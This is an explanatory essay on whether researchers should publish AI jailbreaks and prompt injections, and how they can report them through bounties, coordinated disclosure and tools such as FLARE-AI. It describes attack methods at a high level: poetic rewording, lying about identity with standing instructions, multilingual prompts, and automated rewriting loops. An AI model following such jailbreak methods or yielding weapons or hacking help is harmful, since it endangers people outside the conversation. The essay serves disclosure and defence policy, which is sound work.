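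Some organisations respond by reviewing research before they release it. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page warns that publications on AI and cyber threats can create serious security risks, and says that all its materials go through expert review first for this reason. The Forum still publishes, and released a paper on managing advanced cyber risks in February 2026. But it doesn't say on the page who the reviewers are or what they would remove. Independent reviewers would make the policy more convincing, because the Forum's members build the models and it could be tempted to call an embarrassing result hazardous.

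### Who already knows, and can anyone fix it?

OpenAI prompted an earlier version of this argument in 2019, when it delayed the release of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. The company called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that the delay was futile. One of them also drew a comparison with computer security, noting that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

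In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether lessons from software apply to AI. Their framework compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

How much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, but also on whether they can use it. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. Ready-made code extends the zone to less skilled people, and even a paper without code may prompt others to write some.

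Publishing an attack method adds little for defenders who already know about it. If they don't, its value to them depends on how many more people will work on the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, for example when they use a published detector to find out which attacks it misses.

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers who are deciding whether to publish to consider what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. They reject the common excuse that another group would soon have published the same thing, because if every group reasons this way, every group will publish.

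Ordinary software flaws are their example of knowledge that favours defence. Attackers are quite likely to find such a flaw themselves, because there is a constant supply. Engineers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. Websites can apply it at once, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Publication therefore tends to help defence, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare the patch. It still helps some attackers, however. Anthropic reports that criminals race to exploit newly patched flaws on machines whose owners haven't updated them.

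Publication does much less for defence with mechanical locks. Many offices and apartment buildings have a master key that opens every door. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that the only simple and completely effective countermeasure was to give up master keys. Building owners all over the world would have had to replace locks by hand, and would have lost a useful system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

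Whether publishing a jailbreak helps defenders can depend heavily on how quickly the developer fixes it. Suppose, as an invented example, that if nobody publishes a certain jailbreak, ten attackers will discover it on day 30 and the developer will fix it on day 300. Those attackers can use it for 270 days each, or 2,700 attacker-days in total. If a researcher publishes it on day 0, 200 people can use it immediately, but the developer also learns of it. Publication then reduces the total only if the fix comes in less than 13.5 days. A fix on day 7 limits the total to 1,400 attacker-days, while a fix on day 60 allows 12,000.

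The researcher can do better than either option by telling the developer privately on day 0. If the fix still arrives on day 7, the ten attackers are too late, and the researcher can then publish without adding any attacker-days. If no fix is possible, publishing raises the number of attackers from ten to 200 for as long as people use the model. Attackers differ in how much harm they can do, so a count of attacker-days is only a rough guide.

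Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They were thinking of misuse that exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice.

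Jailbreaks fit this argument only partly. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once, more easily than most software companies can, but the repair may not work. Prompt injection is harder to deal with because the many companies that build agents may each need to add their own controls. Downloadable models are like the master-key locks because flawed copies stay in use. But a jailbreak prompt for such a model adds little if people can already remove its safeguards, so the decision to publish matters more for a tool that removes them, such as Heretic, than for another prompt.

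### How quickly do developers repair jailbreaks?

Public evidence on repair times is mostly anecdotal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They also complain that confidentiality agreements hide how quickly companies respond, and want an independent body to publish repair times for each model. Until someone does, nobody outside the companies can put real figures into a calculation like the one above.

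A repair before launch can work against a specific attack. OpenAI made one for GPT-5.6 Sol that stopped the best jailbreak its own search had found. But OpenAI controlled the attack, the model and the launch date, so the conditions for a repair were unusually favorable.

An outsider who reports a flaw may wait much longer for a fix. In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX told Anthropic that a few simple sentences could get Claude to attack a computer network. According to The Spokesman-Review, the loophole was still open weeks later. It is hard to close partly because doing so might also stop companies from using Claude to test their own defences. Software engineers rarely face this problem when they fix a bug, because few people have a legitimate use for one.

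In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the flaw without telling him, but he had no way of knowing whether publishing the jailbreak would be safe.

These cases suggest that a developer can block a known attack quickly, but may not want to or may decide that the side effects are too serious. Some researchers therefore publish early, hoping that public pressure will force a repair. This puts other people's safety at risk. In the invented example, a researcher who expects a fix within a week but gets one after two months causes over four times as much harm as silence would have.

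### Can a few examples block a whole class?

Publishing an attack method is safer if a developer can use a few examples to block every attack of the same kind. Otherwise, the developer has to block each prompt separately, and attackers can get around each block by changing a few words. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

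The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that defending against known attacks doesn't give broad protection against new ones. Three of the defences they broke, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, had trained models on a range of attacks in the hope that resistance would extend to new ones. The same types of attack succeeded with prompt-based defences as without them, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks but doesn't generalise.

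Both sides could be right, since a defence may stop one class of attack and still fail against an expert who switches to another. But most of the people whom publication helps are not experts, and can copy a method but not invent a replacement. Blocking the published class of attack would stop many of them, even if it hardly slowed a skilled red team. A modest fix may therefore matter more to the decision whether to publish than its record against adaptive attackers suggests.

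The argument weakens if copying a method and adapting it become equally easy. Researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing requests in poetic language. One of them, Piercosma Bisconti, told the newspaper that poetry was one example and that nearly any change of style could work. If a developer blocked verse, attackers could still try many other styles, and a language model can rewrite text in all of them.

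Attackers have already automated this kind of revision for other purposes. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious programs and rewrote any that had been caught until they were no longer detected. The same loop would work on a blocked prompt, although a developer that runs its own model can watch for an account that keeps trying variations and ban it.

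### Are prompt injections like unpatched software flaws?

In November 2025, two security specialists argued over public collections of prompt injection attacks. Disesdi Susanna Cox objected in *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem* to red teams that put libraries of attack prompts on the open internet. OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping useful information from an adversary. Miessler (2025) replied the same day in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* and quoted her at length.

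Cox mainly argued that these attacks "are not patchable". Even if a company hardened its system against 50,000 prompts, she wrote, an almost unlimited number of variations would remain. An attacker could take a published prompt, even one the company had already blocked, and alter it until a version worked. She concluded that a red team that publishes a library of its test prompts endangers every client it has ever had.

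Miessler recast the argument as a question of whether prompt injections are more like zero-days or Metasploit. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has a patch, and security researchers generally agree not to publish zero-days immediately. Metasploit is a public toolkit of known software attacks, which defenders also use for testing. Cox thought prompt injections were more like zero-days. Miessler thought they were closer to Metasploit, because defenders need to understand how the attacks work and can reduce the risk without a complete fix. Miessler suggested that even a 50–90% reduction would be significant.

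That range is Miessler's own rough figure, and its usefulness depends on what he is counting. A control that blocks 90% of attempts will probably still fail against an attacker who can make ten independent attempts. It helps much more if the attacker gets only one attempt, or if the first failed attempt raises an alarm.

Miessler also argued that anyone planning large-scale attacks already knew how to build software that combines and varies prompts. This is plausible for the most skilled attackers, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication by its effect on them alone. A prompt library helps people who couldn't have built such software. He also cited research on whether publishing attack tools helps defenders, which found mixed results that leaned towards yes. This research is weak evidence because his own AI system produced it, using more than 64 agents to argue the two sides.

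Hiding one library protects clients less than Cox implies if working variations are almost unlimited and easy to reach, because an attacker can then start from a prompt they wrote themselves. Her argument is strongest where a good starting prompt is hard to find.

Neither comparison fits very well. A developer can filter out a published prompt, whereas a zero-day has no patch yet. But the underlying weakness may remain, as it did in master-key locks. Metasploit's attacks mostly become less useful as owners update their software, but no update fixes prompt injection as completely.

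The two also disagreed about what red teams publish. Miessler said that he and the testers he knew did not publish prompts that had worked against real customers, though they might share a technique or category. Cox assumed that a team used the same library on clients that it made public. If Miessler's account is typical, clients face less danger than she claimed, but he was vouching for himself and people he knew.

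### Do real offenders use published methods?

People arguing about disclosure often cite reports of terrorists and criminals jailbreaking models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals. These cases show that offenders get past safeguards, but where their methods come from is much less clear.

The Boko Haram account comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her study. Former members of one faction said foreign operatives had visited their camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, in one case about 30 to 50 people. The trainers brought laptops and taught the commanders to write prompts and jailbreak models. Users could ask the trainers for help if a model refused a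 request, and they changed accounts when a company blocked one.

The fighters therefore learned the methods in person, through contacts linked to Islamic State. It is unclear from the summary whether the trainers had read published research, copied prompts from the internet or worked out the methods themselves. Keeping papers from the fighters would have made little difference, but keeping them from the trainers might have. Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the same tactics would work on current models.

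The best evidence for the Russian case is the offender's own records. The security company Trend Micro obtained 200 logs of sessions in which a Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro" used Google's Gemini between 19 March and 21 April 2026. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that he controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and gained access to its database. He got past Gemini's safeguards by lying about who he was and giving it standing instructions.

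That approach takes no knowledge of machine learning, and a determined person could easily think of it unaided. Like the LayerX finding, it needs only plain sentences. Publication probably made little difference to an attack this simple. The software for running his network was more worrying. Trend Micro found that the whole operation fitted into three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes, so anyone who got them could copy it.

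Criminals and extremists also pass methods to each other:

- BI.ZONE's *Dark AI*, by a security company, analysed more than 7,400 underground posts about AI and found that over 77% concerned getting round the restrictions on public models.
- University of Hong Kong's *Russian Hacker Jailbreaks Claude to Turn into an AI-Powered Penetration Testing Platform* (2026) relays a report that a user called "Trim" shared supposed methods for bypassing Claude Opus on a Russian-language forum in March 2026.
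- DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) quotes researchers who saw extremists exchanging prompts and links to conversations on messaging channels.

This trade supports the view that attackers can manage without academic papers. It also lets one forum member who reads a paper pass its contents to thousands who don't. Shevlane and Dafoe argue more generally that sharing among attackers multiplies the effect of any one discovery.

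Boasts on these forums are unreliable because sellers and show-offs have reason to exaggerate. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that one user claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5 within a day of its release. According to Google, the seller of an underground service called Xanthorox claimed it was an independent model, but it relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers didn't need to know any jailbreaks because the seller had already done the jailbreaking.

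Many would-be attackers may not need a jailbreak. DW reports that Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist use. It judged 32% of the replies usable, and 42% when the same requests included an innocent-sounding purpose. A newly published jailbreak would have added little to what plain requests already obtained from the less well-defended models in that test. It could matter a great deal for a well-defended model, which is also likely to be more capable.

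Offenders read some published security work. Anthropic found that one data thief appeared to search bug bounty reports for information about his targets, though those reports concerned ordinary software and websites. No offender's jailbreak in the cases here was traced to a research paper, but investigators would have trouble recognising such a link after a prompt had passed through several forums and rewrites.

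Developers could use their own records to test whether publishing an attack helps attackers. After a researcher publishes one, a company could search its stored conversations for distinctive parts of the prompt and count the accounts that used them each day before and after publication. A sharp rise would suggest copying, while use before publication would show that attackers already had the method. This count would be better evidence than anything now public, though the company would have to separate criminals from curious users and other researchers, and it would miss heavily reworded copies.

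### Where to draw the line

As a compromise, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but be allowed to describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. This is a sensible rule for models that a company runs on its own servers, because it gives the developer time to repair the flaw and lets the public learn that the safeguards failed and roughly how.

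Publishing only a general description of an attack makes the findings harder to check. If nobody outside the company can see the prompts or replies, readers can't tell whether a reported jailbreak produced dangerous instructions or nonsense that a judge wrongly rated as dangerous. A researcher could give the full material to a few independent experts and publish their verdict with the general description.

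It is harder to judge whether releasing code helps defenders or attackers more. Microsoft gives away PyRIT, a tool for running attacks, while OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private. Both choices are defensible, because PyRIT mostly saves labour for people who already have a method or an attacker model, whereas GPT-Red can find new attacks that its user couldn't have devised. A developer can also release its testing software with old attacks and withhold the new ones, much as FAR.AI withheld part of its library.

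Waiting for a fix before publishing makes less sense for downloadable models, because a new version doesn't change the copies people already have. If attackers already know a method, publishing it can at least warn people who are deciding whether to build on that model. If attackers don't know the method and it works on copies that thousands of people have downloaded, the reasons for keeping the details private still apply after a 90-day disclosure period.

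## How can an outside researcher report a flaw, and may they publish it?

Suppose Ana, a biologist with no ties to any AI company, finds a universal jailbreak. It gets detailed answers to dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and hacking from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. She wants the companies to fix it, and she wants to publish what she learned. OpenAI might pay her $50,000 for the biology part, but she would have to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Anthropic would let her publish the hacking part once they had agreed on the timing, but it wouldn't pay her. Google's bounty programme for AI flaws wouldn't accept the jailbreak.

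### How computer security handles disclosure

Ana would have an easier time reporting an ordinary software flaw, because the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) takes such reports and passes them to the companies concerned. Its predecessor dates from November 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet and the people fighting it had no central place to exchange warnings and fixes. Communications of the ACM reports that a memo to the head of DARPA, the US military's research agency, recommended a permanent team to respond to such emergencies. The Computer Emergency Response Team opened at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November.

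Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor first, allows a set time for a fix, and then publishes. A coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, helps if the vendor doesn't answer or if one flaw affects many vendors' products. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA records the report, analyses the flaw with the vendor and works on a fix. It may then give users time to install the fix before telling the public. If the vendor doesn't respond, CISA may publish after 45 days.

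A temporary embargo gives the vendor time to protect its customers and assures the researcher that the vendor can't keep the flaw secret after a set date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this arrangement as a compromise reached after a long struggle between researchers and vendors. The embargo usually lasted a few months, during which researchers could still privately warn other affected companies.

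Ana could send her jailbreak to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* lets her use a pseudonym, and she can ask the staff not to give vendors her contact details. But the process works best when the vendor can fix the flaw, and *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) treats the vendor's role in supplying a fix as central. A deadline would let Ana publish without waiting indefinitely, but a jailbreak may have no complete fix, so the attack she published might still work.

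### Could she be banned or sued for testing?

Ana has probably broken the companies' rules before she reports anything, because their usage policies forbid probing for harmful outputs. Researchers have asked developers for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith.

Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several collaborators have argued for about two years that good-faith research should have legal protection. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), they began by calling for this protection and for extending coordinated disclosure from security flaws to safety flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) then proposed broad disclosure programmes that include legal protection. It also proposed a standard format for reports and better ways to share them between companies.

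Government agencies support disclosure programmes for software in general. In July, the NSA (2026) announced that it had joined CISA and Japanese and Dutch counterparts in publishing guidance on setting up such programmes. According to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, the guidance recommends safe-harbour wording and includes a sample clause that suppliers can adapt.

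AI companies have adopted safe harbour more fully for conventional security flaws than for jailbreaks. In the May 2026 policy for its general bug bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules, but it alone decides whether the research qualifies. The policy excludes jailbreaks from the programme, so Ana can't be sure that the promise covers her. The policy also doesn't mention account bans, which could end her research even if Anthropic took no legal action.

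An outside researcher would be better protected in a company's invited programme, where she is authorised to attack its model. But to join, she has to accept the company's terms on what she can say afterwards.

### The paid programmes for biology

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that, in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic was then starting to test one with HackerOne, which runs bug bounties.

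By July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had ongoing programmes for biology. That month OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty on GPT-5.5 into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Since 27 July the programme has covered only GPT-5.6, though OpenAI said it would tell participating researchers about later changes. To apply, Ana would give her name, affiliation and experience, and she would sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) if OpenAI accepted her.

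OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, defined a universal jailbreak narrowly. An entrant had to find one prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed would get the full $25,000, though OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial success. If Ana's method needs a different prompt for each question, or several rounds of conversation, it might earn only a partial award even if it is just as useful to an attacker.

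Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Accepted participants get a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a model with the same safeguards as the company's most advanced release. Anthropic then scores the model's answers for detail and accuracy, using an internal rubric and its own discretion.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own terms refer only to biology. Ana may therefore have no way to be paid for reporting her chemical findings. OpenAI also has separate bounties for safety and security, and she would have to work out whether either would accept them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that several of OpenAI's reporting options may cover the same kind of flaw.

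### What she could say after signing

If Ana joins Anthropic's programme, she may tell people that it exists and that she takes part. She needs the company's express consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, even one that Anthropic has fixed. She also has to keep quiet about the test questions, the safeguards, the models and the other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely keep, share or publish whatever she submits. OpenAI's April terms put all prompts, replies, findings and communications under the NDA.

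This is very different from coordinated disclosure, because Ana never reaches a date when she can publish. She may also be unable to warn other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether someone who has submitted a jailbreak to one developer may report it to another whose model has the same weakness. That is a serious drawback for Ana, whose jailbreak works on three companies' models. She could try to contact all three before signing anything, but she would have to find someone at each who would read her report.

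The companies do have reasons for confidentiality. In its general bug bounty, Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate disclosure "to prevent potential harm to our services, customers, and other parties". Confidentiality matters more when the tests concern biological weapons, because the questions alone could point a reader towards dangerous knowledge, and the company would have to replace them if they leaked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that premature publication is a serious risk.

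Those reasons justify keeping prompts, questions and harmful answers private, perhaps permanently. They are much weaker grounds for stopping Ana from writing, a year after a fix, that she found a universal jailbreak and the company took four months to block it. That information would give attackers little help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the current terms do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. The breadth of the terms supports their conclusion, although neither company has had to publicly explain why it refused a particular request to publish.

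The terms may also put off skilled testers. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially with no guarantee of payment. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, most reactions on the technology forum Hacker News were critical, and one user in the field said signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stayed away, but the companies could find out by asking people who start an application and don't finish it.

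### Anthropic's open channel for hacking

After the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models are affected. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

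In late November 2026, the company's page still directed researchers to the channel and described it as being for Fable 5, although Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in September.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the terms for hacking are more open than those for biology because of outside pressure. The government's intervention gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it could handle reports. Their explanation fits the timing, but the subjects also differ, since instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the jailbreak is fixed. This difference justifies stricter rules for harmful answers in biology, though it doesn't explain why Ana can tell Google about a hacking jailbreak but may be forbidden to tell it about a biological one.

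Anthropic's general bug bounty is also less restrictive than its biology programme. The company says it supports researchers' right to publish and will never restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But Ana would still have to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before disclosing a flaw in its systems, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it. A company that never answered could delay her indefinitely, which CISA's 45-day rule prevents.

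People who want to report a jailbreak outside these programmes can email Anthropic, which asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that someone who isn't accepted into a bounty has nowhere to disclose a biological or chemical jailbreak safely. This is slightly too strong, since Anthropic's policy gives an address for such reports. However, Anthropic makes no stated commitment about how it will handle a jailbreak sent there. Its promise to acknowledge submissions within three business days appears in the policy's terms for security flaws.

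### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google pays researchers who report many kinds of AI flaw. By October 2025, they had earned more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. That month, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the launch of a dedicated AI bug bounty programme, but jailbreaks were out of scope.

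Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two practical reasons from an earlier version of the programme. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw.

The first reason holds for a chatbot that swears at the person who tricked it, but not for one that helps with weapons, because the people in danger are outside the conversation. Duplicates are a real problem because a small change of wording can make an old jailbreak look new, but they mainly complicate the decision about whom to pay. Google could accept reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for hacking, and group them by method later.

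For the 2025 programme, Google gave a broader reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the company "cares deeply" about content issues but thinks a bounty is the wrong format for them, and wants people to use the reporting buttons in its products instead.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried to report a jailbreak to Google. One option was to mark a reply with a thumbs-down and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe". Google didn't acknowledge the report or offer a way to track it. Another was a legal form for explaining why the content was unlawful in the user's country, and Google warned that it might not act on the form. Neither option had a place to describe a method that works on hundreds of questions. Ana could report one bad answer, but the engineer who read her report might block that answer and never learn about the jailbreak.

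Sources differ on which prompt attacks Google's programme covers. Infosecurity Magazine lists prompt injections among the exclusions, while Longpre and colleagues count three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as in scope.

Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their bounties, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI directs people to the safety email address that gave Barton-Cooper only an automated reply.

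| Channel | Subject | Who can use it | Payment for a universal jailbreak | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Biology | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 | No findings, under the April 2026 terms |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Biology | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they take part |
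| Anthropic's cyber channel | Hacking with Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, once Anthropic has agreed on the timing |
| Google's product buttons | Any harmful reply | Any user | None | No agreement to sign |

### The case for an outside referee

If Ana's report reaches the right team, the company whose safeguards failed will decide how serious the failure was. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that each developer uses its own standard, often unpublished, and has a reason to understate how serious failures are because it likes to say that its models withstood outside attacks.

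They also suspect that companies ignore reports because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after public criticism. This shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but not that any company left a jailbreak report unanswered because it feared a lawsuit. Reports would also go unanswered if a company had too few staff to handle them.

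Gleave has first-hand experience of the system, because FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI, other developers, the EU AI Office and other government bodies. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetable for repairs, and don't guarantee that they will act. The complaint is somewhat more credible because he risks annoying his clients by making it. He could also benefit from the remedy, since an independent body would need expert testers like those FAR.AI employs.

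They want four changes from developers straight away:

- NDAs narrow enough to allow the high-level publication already described, and to let researchers notify governments and other affected developers.
- A published rubric for severity, with an independent expert to hear appeals. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would publish how often they did so.
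- Reporting routes that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Regular sharing of jailbreak data and defences between companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already met part of the third request when the essay appeared on 3 August, because their biology bounties accept applications all year. The change to NDAs would help Ana most, because she could then warn every affected company.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house. After an identity check, Ana would send it one report. Its experts would rate the jailbreak against a common standard and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to fix it. Ana could then publish with credit and would get a bounty funded by the developers. The clearing house would also report how many jailbreaks each model had and how long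 the fixes took.

This would give the researcher roughly what CERT/CC gives someone who finds a software flaw, plus money. Independence may be the hardest part, because the developers would pay the bounties and help write the standard. A clearing house would also hold many jailbreaks that still worked, and Longpre and colleagues warn that putting unfixed flaws in one place makes a tempting target for attackers.

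### One form for every company

In July 2026, a group that includes Longpre released part of this system, a free online form called FLARE-AI that produces one report for many recipients. Before building it, the group compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

Zhu and colleagues found that a conscientious reporter has to fill in many forms. A form used by OpenAI had 7 fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53. They estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Developers told the team that they want to know the model's version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was, but most of the forms asked only for the model's name. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, but that count includes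 ordinary security programmes and leaves out the biology bounties.

FLARE-AI first asks Ana whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs her to the proper authorities and won't take the report, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. Otherwise, she has six questions to answer and can fill in up to 30 fields. The site suggests recipients based on the models she names, and she chooses among them. She can also download the report and send it herself. The site doesn't keep a copy, which avoids the risk of storing reports in one place but also means it can't grade them or follow up with companies that ignore them.

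CERT/CC could do some of that work. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for handling flaws. CERT/CC's specialists would review Ana's report and, if they thought it justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They could give the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known software flaw, and publish a note about it. To do this for jailbreaks, they would have to answer Google's question of when two jailbreaks count as one flaw.

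FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had advised on the design, but that did not commit them to acting on reports. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers who filed reports on real flaws, then clarified confusing terms and added missing options. They did not measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs, leaving that to future work.

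CISA announced a new system, VINCE-NT, and said that after 17 November 2026 anyone who wanted the agency to act would have to file there. A report that FLARE-AI sent to CERT/CC's older system would still reach CERT/CC, but unless FLARE-AI also connects to VINCE-NT, Ana would have to file separately with CISA.

Companies can also pass reports to each other. Under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, Anthropic could in principle tell OpenAI and Google about Ana's jailbreak, but it is hard to know whether it would. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for figures on how much members use the agreement. Ana can't send a report under the agreement herself, and she couldn't check whether anyone else had.

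### When the government keeps the findings

Researchers can also lose control of their findings when a government runs the exercise. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where about 40 researchers attacked AI systems. The researchers found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays reporting by WIRED. By August 2025, NIST had not published the report on the exercise.

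The targets were Meta's Llama model, a platform called Anote, a video avatar generator from Synthesia and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Testers got other systems to reveal personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks. Testers also reportedly found some categories in NIST's list of AI risks too vague to use.

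People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. One participant suspected that the Trump administration's hostility to work on diversity and inclusion had played a part. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to AI and weapons of mass destruction. These explanations come mostly from unnamed people. NIST and its parent agency, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for this kind of red teaming.

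The companies' representatives attended the event, so they could have learned about flaws in their products there. The loss mainly affected everyone else, including firms that had built products on Llama and might have wanted to test them in Gujarati. Kennedy and colleagues later described what appears to be the same exercise in their 2025 paper, so some of the information became public. NIST and the testers could have avoided much of the dispute by agreeing on a publication date before the event, as a researcher and a vendor do under coordinated disclosure.

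## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way past the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic called the finding minor, but the US government treated it as a threat to national security and imposed export controls, which led Anthropic to cut off every customer for nearly three weeks. There was no agreed scale for rating the severity of a jailbreak at the time, and AI developers have since drafted two.

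### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Like the later 5.1 versions, they were the same model with different safeguards. Only trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use Mythos 5.

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The White House learned of the finding on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it during a call about something else. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

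On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

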